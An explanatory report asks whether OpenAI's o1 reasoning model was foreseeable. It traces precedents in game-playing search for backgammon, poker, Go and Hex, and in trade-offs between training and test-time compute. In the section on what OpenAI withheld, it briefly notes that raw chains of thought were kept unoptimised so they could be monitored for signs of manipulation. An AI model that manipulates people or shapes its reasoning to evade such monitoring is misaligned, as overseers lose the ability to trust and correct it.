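# Were reasoning models foreseeable? The precedents for OpenAI's o1 in game search and chain of thought

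## What a reasoning model is, and what foreseeing one would mean

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought, a series of written intermediate steps, before its final answer. OpenAI announced its first, o1, on September 12, 2024. According to *How far can reasoning models scale?*, by the research group Epoch AI, earlier systems arguably had some of the same features, but o1 popularized the term and was the first to show big gains over the previous best models on standard tests.

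People disagreed from the first day about how new o1 was. OpenAI (2024) announced it as "a new level of AI capability" and so restarted its model numbering at 1. On a forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Rute called the approach "very reminiscent" of methods that already worked for formal theorem proving (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*). Both reactions can be right, because "o1" covers several things, and a person might have foreseen some of them but not others. Separating them requires some explanation of how o1 works.

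### How a language model answers a question

How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, but not both? The answer is 41.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Raschka points out in *Autoregressive text generation* that the model can't start on a token until the previous one exists, so a long answer takes many consecutive steps.

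If the model goes straight to a number, it has only one or two steps to do all the counting. A likely result is 47, the answer to the more common question about numbers divisible by 3 or 5 with no exclusion. If it first writes that there are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5, and 6 multiples of both, those written lines are the chain of thought. Each figure becomes part of the text that the next prediction draws on, so the last step is only 33 + 20 − 2 × 6 = 41.

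The probabilities initially come from pretraining. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research center, describes pretraining as guessing, checking and updating. Given "Mary had a little," the model assigns probabilities to the next word. The training program compares these with the actual next word, "lamb," and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make "lamb" more probable next time. Repeating this over a large share of the text on the internet teaches a model a great deal about grammar, facts and even problem solving. But the model is only trained to predict text that people wrote, so without other training it may respond to the question about 3 and 5 with another exercise, as if continuing a worksheet.

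In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own text, and training rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two common forms. One rewards outputs that people prefer, while the other rewards outputs that are verifiably correct and is suited to mathematics and code.

In the second form, the model would attempt the sample question 16 times. *RL for LLMs*, a set of 2026 lecture slides by the OpenAI researcher Brown, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the same number of attempts per question for its R1-Zero model. A program checks the final number in each attempt. If five attempts end in the correct answer, 41, the update makes the tokens in those five chains more probable and those in the other eleven less probable. Nobody has shown the model how to count. Researchers call this an outcome reward because it depends only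 on the final answer. Over many questions, habits that tend to precede right answers, such as checking whether "or" includes "both," become more frequent.

### Two places to spend computation

Training compute is the computation a developer uses once, to fit the model's parameters. Test-time compute is what the model uses each time it answers a question, and it is far smaller for a single answer. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* explains that generating one token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. A deliberately high guess for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, is 100 billion parameters in use. That gives 200 billion operations per token, or 10^14 for a typical reply of 500 tokens. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would take 2 × 10^15. Pretraining a leading model takes around 10^25, as much as about five billion of those long answers.

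For years training budgets rose quickly, while a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny, as Brown notes. This left plenty of room to spend more per question if anyone could find a way to make the spending useful. An operator can also limit the extra spending to hard questions, whereas pretraining a model ten times larger raises the cost of every query. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of spending 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything else.

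### What OpenAI announced

That day OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. It also published results for o1 itself, which it released in December. OpenAI's technical post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributed the gains to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that trained the model to use its chain of thought productively. In training, the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one wasn't working.

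| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics), one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition problems), one attempt | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), one attempt | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

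The most quoted comparison of the launch came from the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high school mathematics students, on which GPT-4o scored 13% and o1 scored 83%. Those figures match the scores for a majority vote among 64 attempts, though the product announcement does not mention the vote. o1 scored 74% with a single attempt, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published the day after the launch by the organizers of a contest built on visual puzzles, concluded more generally that no single benchmark score describes a system that can use a variable amount of test-time compute.

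The gains were also uneven. OpenAI's human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some natural language tasks. On the 400 public ARC puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, but this only matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model from Anthropic. o1-preview also took 70 hours to complete the test, while Claude took 30 minutes.

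### The two charts

The technical post included two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, the left one plotted against compute spent on reinforcement learning and the right one against test-time compute. In both, the points rose along a roughly straight line. The compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor.

A straight line on such a chart means

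accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where *b* is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase buys. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a 2025 paper from Oxford, read values off both charts. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute took accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, which makes *b* about 30. Ten more points therefore always cost the same multiple, 10^(1/3), or a little over double. If 20% accuracy costs one unit of compute per question, 30% costs about 2.2 units, 70% costs about 46, and 80% costs 100. The first ten-point gain adds about one unit to the bill and the last adds 54.

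Reinforcement learning was the less efficient way to raise accuracy. Increasing it a hundredfold raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, so each gain of ten points required four or five times as much. Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% would require 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

The line cannot continue forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and it is probably the middle of an S-shaped curve. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) observes that blind repeated attempts, scored by whether any of them is correct, produce similar lines. The line's straightness is therefore not a sign of good reasoning, and the published data could not show how much o1 improved on brute force. The charts did show that accuracy kept rising with extra compute over a hundredfold range, though each equal gain required multiplying the compute by roughly the same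 large factor.

### What OpenAI withheld

The horizontal axes had no numbers. OpenAI did not disclose how much computation the reinforcement learning took, which problems it used or how it rewarded the answers. ARC Prize guessed that it used automatic checking for mathematics and code and human labels for less formal tasks. Developers could not set the amount of thinking themselves. Users saw a summary written by the model instead of the raw chain of thought. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor the chain for signs of, for example, manipulation. That meant not training the chain to look acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show users the resulting text. It also cited competitive advantage.

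Outsiders have had to estimate the cost of o1's reinforcement learning from models with published details. The closest is DeepSeek-R1, whose benchmark scores resemble o1's. Epoch AI estimates that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost around $1 million, or about 20% of the cost of pretraining the underlying model. o1's figure could be quite different. Still, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* concludes that o1's advantage over GPT-4o did not come from a lot more training compute.

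The source of the improvement is easier to see in two Anthropic models, one of them a reasoning model probably built from the other. Ord compared them and found that reinforcement learning improved performance only modestly when answers were kept the same length. The larger gain came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, which the training had made productive. If o1 was similar, a forecast based only on the growth of training compute would have missed most of the improvement.

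These models have improved greatly since o1. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page ranks o1-preview 151st of 247 models in 2026, down from second of 71 at its release. The page lists a best score of 100% on a mock AIME where o1-preview scored 31%. Brown says that o1 worked for seconds at a time and that the systems of 2026 work for days or weeks.

### Five claims inside one word

"Reasoning models were foreseeable" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the next.

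*Direction* is the claim that language models would gain substantially from reasoning at length before answering. It does not specify how to get them to do so. Someone could have held it while expecting that clever prompts, or a separate search program built around an ordinary model, would be enough.

The narrower claim, about *method*, is that reinforcement learning on the chains of thought themselves would deliver the gain. Researchers had plausible alternatives, including training on solutions written by people. Rute's remark shows that a specialist recognized the method at once. But recognizing a method after it has worked is easier than picking it out from the alternatives beforehand, and hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable a known outcome was, makes the two hard to tell apart.

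*Date* means the deadline a prediction sets. The prediction has to be that a public model would exist by September 2024, which excludes "eventually" and research agendas with no timetable.

To predict the *size* of the gain, a forecaster needed to give a number for a stated compute budget. With a single attempt at each problem, the gain over GPT-4o on the AIME was 35 points for the model that OpenAI released in September and 65 for the one it held back. More attempts would have changed these figures. Several of the earlier estimates instead express size as the increase in training compute that would have brought the same benefit.

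*Breadth* is how far the gains would extend beyond tasks with checkable answers. It was the least settled of the five at launch, and the raters' indifference on some language tasks was an early reason for caution. In 2025 Epoch AI still considered it highly uncertain how well this kind of training would transfer to "fuzzier domains" outside mathematics and code. Forethought's rule of thumb was that extra thinking helps most where solutions are objectively verifiable, or where people also need a long time. A forecaster could have applied that rule before o1 existed, but could not have used it to determine where the gains would end.

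The probabilities of these claims also multiply. Someone who gave the direction a probability of 80%, the method 50% if the direction was right, and a release by September 2024 30% if both were right would have given the combination only 12%, even without predicting size or breadth. It would be fair to say that this forecaster foresaw the direction, but misleading to say that they foresaw o1.

What could be foreseen also depends on the date, and two dates are useful here. At the end of 2022, ChatGPT was a month old and o1 was more than 20 months away. At the end of 2023, GPT-4 had been public for most of a year and o1 was less than nine months away. A paper from the summer of 2023 can support a claim that o1 was foreseeable at the second date, but not at the first. Ord's readings of the charts help establish what happened, but no forecaster had them at either date because they came after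 o1's release.

This report judges foreseeability from the position of a well-read outsider, who had access to published papers and essays but not to a laboratory's internal results. The restriction matters by the end of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had reportedly started working on reasoning models sometime that year, so its staff may have been seeing early results while everyone else was still arguing from precedent.

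## Search at play time in backgammon, poker and Go

The oldest precedents for o1 come from games. A game program searches by examining many possible continuations before choosing a move. The idea of using search to strengthen a weak player goes back at least to Shannon's 1950 paper on chess. By the end of 2017, researchers had published results for backgammon, poker and Go programs with and without search, so a forecaster in 2022 could have looked them up.

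### Backgammon

In 1996 Tesauro and Galperin, in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, added search to backgammon programs that normally moved immediately. A typical position allows about 20 moves. The computer evaluated each one with what backgammon players call a rollout. It played the rest of the game thousands of times with random dice, using the original program to choose both sides' moves, and averaged the points won. It then made the move with the best average. Competing moves often differ in value by only 0.01 points, so the averages had to be precise, and choosing a single move took about a million decisions by the original program.

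The weakest of their three simple neural networks played about as well as a human beginner. On its own, it lost 0.65 points per game to Tesauro's much stronger program TD-Gammon, which played without lookahead. With rollouts, it lost only 0.02. The network alone took 0.2 milliseconds per move on one processor. Rollouts took 5 seconds per move on 32 processors, about 800,000 times as much computation.

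Tesauro and Galperin also measured how many points each player's errors lost per move on 800 test positions. With rollouts, these losses fell by a factor of 2.5 for a player that moved at random, 3 to 4 for the simple networks, and as much as 6.6 for TD-Gammon. The last figure may be too high, because TD-Gammon's own rollouts were used to score the moves. Still, stronger players tended to improve by a larger factor. Even with rollouts, the random player lost about twice as many points per move as the beginner-level network did without them.

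Brown made a similar point about language models in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. In Brown's view, a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps, so GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have gained almost nothing from reasoning at length. The backgammon results could have suggested this requirement much earlier, though not how good a language model had to be.

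### Poker and Hanabi

Poker researchers put most of their computing into training. Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico was built with more than a million hours of processor-core time (Brown and Sandholm, 2015, *Claudico*). In spring 2015 it played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by about 9 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as the unit of winnings. The university called the loss a statistical tie (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*).

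In *Strategic Games*, a Stanford CS25 lecture given after 2022, Brown recalls that the humans stopped to think about difficult hands while the program simply looked up its move. This is a slight simplification, because Claudico computed its strategy for the last betting round in real time, as Ganzfried's *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (2015) explains. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, thought this was the strongest part of its play.

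Extending the computation to earlier rounds was difficult because hidden cards make it impossible to analyze the rest of a hand in isolation. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate the problem with a coin toss. Player 1 sees the coin and can sell it, for an average of $0.50 if it is heads and −$0.50 if it is tails. Otherwise Player 2 guesses the side, winning $1 from Player 1 if right and paying $1 if wrong. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time, which makes playing worth as much to Player 1 as selling, whichever side came up. If the two selling prices are swapped, Player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, so the best way to guess depends on prices in a part of the game that the players never reached.

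Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe in the journal *Science* how their next program, Libratus, dealt with this:

1. Before the match, Libratus computes a coarse strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. The game has 10^161 decision points, so the blueprint treats similar bets as identical and, in later rounds, similar hands too.
2. When play reaches the third betting round, or earlier if little of the game remains, Libratus sets up the rest of the hand as a smaller game, or subgame, in which it distinguishes every hand.
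3. It adds an exit to the subgame. For each hand the opponent might hold, the opponent can take a payoff equal to the blueprint's estimate of that hand's value instead of playing on. This does the job of the selling prices in the coin toss.
4. Libratus solves the subgame with the exit included and plays the solution. A strategy that was too generous to some hand would lead an opponent with that hand to decline the exit, so the solver has to guard against every hand at once.
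5. If the opponent makes a bet that the subgame doesn't include, Libratus adds the bet and solves again.

Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit in three simplified poker games. They varied how finely the blueprint grouped hands and calculated each strategy's exploitability, which is how much more it loses to a worst-case opponent than perfect play would. Lower figures are better, and those below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

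| Game | Coarse blueprint (200 groups) | Coarse blueprint with search | Finest blueprint | Finest blueprint with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn hold'em (finest: 20,000 groups) | 684.6 | 113.3 | 345.5 | 70.7 |
| Large flop hold'em (finest: 30,000) | 283.7 | 49.1 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Small flop hold'em (finest: 30,000) | 88.7 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 1.7 |

In turn hold'em, a hundredfold increase in the number of groups halved exploitability, while search cut it by a factor of six. In his lecture, Brown extends the first trend and concludes that the blueprint would have to be about 100,000 times larger to match search. The arithmetic is right, since at one halving per hundredfold increase, a sixfold cut takes about 2.6 such increases. But the measurements cover only the first increase. Turn hold'em also has only 55 million hands to group on the turn, about 276,000 times the 200 groups in the coarse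 blueprint. With that many groups, every hand would have its own and grouping would cause no loss. The trend therefore has to steepen somewhere, and the true multiple could be much smaller than 100,000.

This factor was much smaller in both flop games, where the blueprint with 150 times as many groups did slightly better than the coarse one with search. Search was therefore worth just under a 150-fold increase in groups. That is still a large gain, and search cut exploitability about fivefold even with the finest blueprint. But a forecaster who had heard only the 100,000 figure would have known only the most favorable of the three cases. A simpler version of search, which assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point, usually worked well but made one strategy in large flop hold'em almost ten times more exploitable.

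In January 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands, winning about 15 big blinds per 100 hands. Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, put the winnings at $1,766,250 in chips. The match is weaker evidence about search than the table is, because Libratus also used its opponents' bets to find and fill gaps in the blueprint.

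In the lecture, Brown gives several reasons why poker researchers neglected search for so long. Search makes every experiment require more computing, and the annual competition between poker programs limited the computing they could use during play. Above all, researchers thought search might improve performance by a factor of ten, and in all three games it did more than that. Specialists can therefore know about a technique for years and still badly underestimate it, which is a reason not to put too much weight on language model researchers' lack of excitement about test-time compute in 2022.

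Brown's next poker program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Libratus always had to search to the end of the hand, which took too much computation early in the hand. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) introduced a way to stop sooner, using orders of magnitude less computation, and Pluribus likewise looked only a few moves ahead. Training it cost less than $150 in cloud computing, and it ran on 28 processor cores. Brown says it would have been possible 20 years earlier if anyone had known how. If he is right, nobody could have predicted its date from trends in computing power, because it depended on a new idea.

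Search has also helped in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. According to *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021), a learned policy (a rule for choosing moves) averaged 24.23 out of a possible 25 points in the two-player game. A search method called SPARTA, which tests moves in simulated games much as the backgammon rollouts did, raised the average to as much as 24.61, recovering about half of the points the policy had been losing. The share of perfect games rose from 63% to about 75%. The paper suggests that further search added little because the policy was already so strong. But on a harder version with fewer hints, a more powerful search method clearly beat SPARTA.

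### Tree search and the AlphaZero loop

Go programs use a more selective method called Monte Carlo tree search. The best-documented example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of who will win.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how the search uses these outputs. For every move in the tree, the program stores the network's initial probability *P*, the number of visits so far *N*, and the average value of the positions it has led to, *Q*. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

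Q + c × P / (1 + N),

where *c* controls how much the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1. Move A has a probability of 0.6, nine visits and an average value of 0.50, so its total is 0.56. Move B has a probability of 0.3, one visit and an average value of 0.45, so its total is 0.60. The next simulation tries B, even though A looks better so far, because the program has hardly examined B. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program favors the moves with the most visits.

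These visit counts usually point to much better moves than the network's first guess, so they can serve as training data. AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, searching before every move, and records both the search's move probabilities, π, and the eventual winner, *z*. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term is smallest when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second when its move probabilities match those from the search. The improved network makes the next searches stronger, those searches provide better training data, and so on.

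Three days of this loop, starting from random play, produced a program that won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind's AlphaZero then applied the same loop to chess and shogi as well.

A few months before AlphaGo Zero, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced essentially the same idea using the board game Hex and called it expert iteration. A slow search acts as the expert, and a fast network learns to imitate it. Tesauro and Galperin had already suggested in 1996 that a network could learn from the values of the moves that rollouts selected. Expert iteration needs only a slow procedure that finds better answers than the model's first attempt. Because it doesn't require a tree or a game, it is a closer precedent for o1's training than AlphaGo Zero itself.

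### The 100,000-fold claim in Go

DeepMind also trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days. With five seconds of search per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, scored 3,055, which is below the program that beat Lee Sedol (3,739) and slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo. Brown said in the Stanford lecture that nobody had yet built a network that could beat top humans at Go without search.

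How much more training would the network have needed to make up the difference? Brown uses a rule of thumb that 120 Elo points require either doubling the model's size and training or doubling the search. The required multiple is then

2^(gap / 120).

A gap of 2,000 points takes 16.7 doublings, or about 100,000 times as much. The published gap of 2,130 points takes about 220,000 times as much. Brown's rounded ratings of 5,200 and 3,000 are 2,200 points apart, so exactly 100,000 times as much would mean 440 points per tenfold increase, slightly more than the 400 the rule implies. These differences don't matter for a claim about orders of magnitude.

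The assumption of a constant gain per doubling is much more important. It has to hold for about 17 doublings, far beyond any network that DeepMind had trained. If each doubling added 100 points, the multiple would be 2.6 million, while a gain of 200 would reduce it to about 1,600. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a study of a public reimplementation of AlphaZero, found that doubling the search added about 200 points even for its final model. The study measured search, so it doesn't show that doubling the training would have added as much, but it does show that the gain per doubling isn't always 120 points.

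Both sides of the comparison also involve search. The network reached 3,055 only by learning from 29 million games in which the program searched before every move. Brown says that without search in training, it "wouldn't even get off the ground." The 100,000 is therefore an estimate of how much more search-assisted training it would take to replace search during play, not of what search is worth compared with pure learning.

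The search also took a lot of computation. At 1,600 simulations per 0.4 seconds, a program can evaluate about 20,000 positions in five seconds, while the network alone evaluates one. The larger network was probably slower, but search still increased the computation per move by a factor on the order of ten thousand. As with o1's answers, this was little computation compared with a training run, but the total grows with the number of users.

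Finally, the computation needed for training falls as methods improve. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, the roboticist Eric Jang noted that KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, needed about 40 times less computation to train a very strong Go player from scratch. Any multiple calculated from AlphaGo Zero therefore applies only to the training methods of 2017. The Go result gave forecasters good evidence that search could be worth several orders of magnitude of training, but little basis for choosing a particular number. Jones measured the trade directly in Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), instead of extrapolating so far.

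### From games to language

The best-known general argument for expecting such results elsewhere is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson." Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. The essay names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit. By 2022 language models were an enormous success for learning but made little use of search.

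Brown drew this conclusion in the lecture. In February 2023 he argued on Imbue's podcast (*Noam Brown, FAIR*, 2023) that a general method of search would make a great deal possible, and in July he made a written prediction. Sutton's essay supports the claim about direction, but not the claims about method, date or size. Brown acknowledged in the lecture that nobody had a general method. Search in poker and Go relied on features of those games that language lacks.

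One difference between games and text is that games have exact rules. In chess or Go, a program can list the legal moves and compute the position that follows each one, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. With text, computing what follows is trivial, because each new token is added to the end. But almost any token is legal, and no rule determines whether a step in an argument is valid. By 2019, DeepMind had partly overcome the need for rules. Its program MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learned its own model of how a game works and played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. However, these games have a clear result to learn from.

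Games also offer fewer choices. A backgammon player has about 20 moves each turn, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers 500 tokens long, one rollout for each possible first token would mean generating 25 million tokens. The model's own probabilities can eliminate most of these options, as AlphaGo Zero's network does in Go, so the number of choices alone doesn't make search impossible. What should count as a move is less clear. A single token rarely decides whether a proof works, but a whole line or solution can take too many forms for a program to list.

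The lack of a definite final score is a more serious problem. A backgammon program can play a simulated game to the end and count the points. During training, automatic checks can score answers in mathematics and code in a similar way, but not essays. Even in mathematics, a user with a new question has no answer key, so a program searching for the answer needs some other way to judge which attempt is best.

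Self-play has limits too. Brown explained in the 2025 interview that when two players compete for a fixed prize, a program that learns by playing itself converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, but this isn't guaranteed outside such games. In Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, a program trained only against copies of itself would have no reason to learn English and might invent a private code, Brown said in the lecture. Language models therefore have to begin with human text, as the original AlphaGo began with human games.

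Hamrick and colleagues raised a different doubt, about which of the results from games would generalize. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), they tested MuZero on a range of tasks with parts of its search removed or altered. On most tasks, search was most useful during training, when it provided better moves to imitate and more informative experience. Shallow search often worked as well as deep search. Adding search at test time helped only slightly in unfamiliar situations, and only when the program's model of its environment was very accurate.

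Someone who knew only the Go ratings might have expected the breakthrough to be a search program wrapped around a language model. Hamrick and colleagues' results gave more reason to expect that search, or something like it, would be used to train a better model. o1 has elements of both, but it learned to search within its chain of thought, whereas people wrote the search procedures for all of these game programs by hand. Early attempts to attach similar procedures to language models were mostly disappointing.

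## The 2021 Hex experiment on trading training for thinking time

The 100,000-fold estimate for Go extended a trend across about 17 doublings that nobody had observed. Measuring the trade-off between training and search directly requires many programs for the same game, trained by different amounts and tested with different amounts of search. Jones (2021), an independent researcher, built such a collection for the board game Hex. The trade-off was a side result, as Jones mainly wanted to know whether low-compute experiments on small problems could predict the results of high-compute experiments on large ones.

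### The experiment

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own two sides. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so Jones could make the game harder one step at a time by enlarging the board. Small boards are also quick to simulate, and an existing program, MoHex, provided a standard of near-perfect play.

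Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using neural networks of different sizes. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models during training, each with a known amount of training compute, and then calculated Elo ratings from matches the snapshots played. The whole project took about 500 hours on graphics processors, or three weeks on a single one. During training and in the main comparison, the models searched 64 nodes per move, where a node is a position that the search adds to its tree.

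For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any snapshot reached with a given amount of training compute. The curve starts flat, at the level of random play, and ends flat, at perfect play. Between the two it follows a straight line on a logarithmic axis:

Elo = a − b × (board size) + 500 × log₁₀(training compute),

where *a* and *b* are constants. Every tenfold increase in training compute therefore adds about 500 Elo points, whatever the size of the board. A larger board only moves the line to the right. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, which comes to a factor of roughly 120,000 between 3×3 and 9×9.

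To test the predictions, Jones fitted the curves to the smaller boards alone and compared them with results from the larger boards. The error shrank roughly exponentially as the fit included more board sizes. Jones had not known beforehand whether ratings would jump at some point, as they might if a program suddenly learned a key idea, but the curves were smooth.

The strongest snapshots came close to perfect play. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), which studied the concepts Jones's programs had learned, reports that the best one won 92% of its games against MoHex when playing black, the side that can always win with perfect play.

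### Fifteen for ten

Jones next varied the amount of search at test time without changing the trained networks. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the test-time compute needed to reach a given rating by a factor of about fifteen. This trade-off held down to a search of one node, where the program plays the network's choice without looking ahead.

In Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute therefore replaced a 15-fold increase in test-time compute. Equivalently, a tenfold increase in test-time compute replaced about a sevenfold increase in training compute, because log₁₀(15) is 1.18 and 10^(1/1.18) is about 7. In 2025, Forethought still cited Jones, along with later work, for the rule that a tenfold increase in test-time compute is often equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of about 3 to 10.

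Suppose that three networks of the same size play equally well with the amounts of search below, and that evaluating a node takes a million operations.

| Training compute (operations) | Nodes per move | Test-time compute per move (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 225 | 2.25 × 10^8 |
| 10^15 | 15 | 1.5 × 10^7 |
| 10^16 | 1 | 10^6 |

Which network needs the least total computation depends on how many moves the program will make. Training the second network instead of the first takes 900 trillion more operations but saves 210 million on each move, so it reduces the total after about 4.3 million moves. The third network needs less than the second only after about 640 million moves. For one excellent move, the first network needs the least, since 210 million extra operations on that move have the same effect as 900 trillion extra operations of training.

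Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a general rule for this choice. If adding β orders of magnitude of training compute saves α orders of magnitude of test-time compute, total compute over the model's life is lowest when training uses α/(α + β) of it. With the Hex values, α = 1.18 and β = 1, that share is 54%.

It is therefore hard to derive o1 from the exchange rate alone. Epoch AI estimated from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company's models were generating about 36 trillion tokens a year. Training a model on a typical 10 trillion tokens would take a similar amount of compute, since training uses about three times as much per token. OpenAI was thus already near the balance that the rule recommends, and an exchange rate close to even gave it little reason to make its models think longer about every question. The case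 for much longer thinking depended on hard questions whose answers are worth far more than average.

The trade also has a limited range. Epoch AI's table of techniques lists a maximum for tree search of 1.6 orders of magnitude in each direction, a factor of about 40, and shows it dropping suddenly to zero as a program approaches perfect play. By that estimate, the 225-fold range in the example is too large.

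### Each snapshot levels off

When Jones gave a single snapshot more search, its rating rose quickly at first and then leveled off. Better-trained snapshots leveled off at higher ratings. The 15-for-10 rate therefore applies to choosing among many snapshots, each used in the range where search still helps it. A single fixed network can't keep improving at that rate by searching longer on each move.

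The leveling off is regular enough to predict. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to part of the results for one of Jones's networks and accurately predicted the ratings at larger search sizes. Gains also level off in Connect Four. In *AlphaViT* (2024), a tree-search program improved greatly between 10 and 1,600 simulations per move, but gained only about 30 more Elo points when simulations increased to 6,400.

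This gave forecasters a reason to doubt that GPT-3 or GPT-4 could match a model several generations ahead just by using an enormous amount of test-time compute, without further training. A better guess would have been that longer thinking and better training had to advance together, with each improvement in the model raising the point at which more thinking stops helping. That is closer to what o1 turned out to be, though the Hex data didn't show what kind of training a language model would need.

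### Why thinking can replace so much training

Jones was surprised that test-time compute could substitute so easily for training compute, because it had seemed much cheaper. Jones later reasoned that test-time compute has to improve the answer to only one case, while training has to improve the answers to every case the program might meet. A Hex network must prepare for a vast number of positions, most of which will never come up in a particular game, but search only has to find a good move in the current position.

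This plausibly explains the worked example, in which a small effort on one move matched millions of times as much training. The argument also isn't specific to board games. A language model's training has to cover every question users might ask, while a chain of thought only has to deal with the current one. A reader in 2021 could have seen this as a reason to expect a similar trade in language. But Jones proposed the explanation after seeing the result and didn't test it, and it doesn't predict the number 15 or any other exchange rate.

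Jones's surprise is evidence that the result was hard to foresee. He knew the AlphaZero literature well enough to reproduce its results on a small budget, yet his intuition about how training and test-time compute would trade off was wrong. Poker researchers had similarly underestimated search. It would therefore be unfair to expect an outsider to have guessed the exchange rate before Jones published it in April 2021.

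### Do the numbers hold in other games?

Jones noticed that a program with twice the training compute of its opponent won about two-thirds of the time, and compared this to a lottery in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent holds two-thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. Jones suggested that a Hex program may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but said the similarity might be a coincidence and asked whether it holds in other games.

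Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove the general form of the lottery result. If attempts at a task are independent and equally costly, the best of *n* attempts beats the best of *m* with odds of *n* to *m*. On the Elo scale that is a lead of

400 × log₁₀(n / m),

so blind repetition earns exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Hex's slope of 500 is a little steeper, and implies that doubling the compute wins about 70% of games.

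Other games don't fit the lottery so well. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players also rotate part of the board after each move. They rated 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs. As in Jones's Hex experiment, ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute until play was nearly perfect, but by only about 220 points per tenfold increase in both games. At that rate, a program with twice the compute wins 59% of the time.

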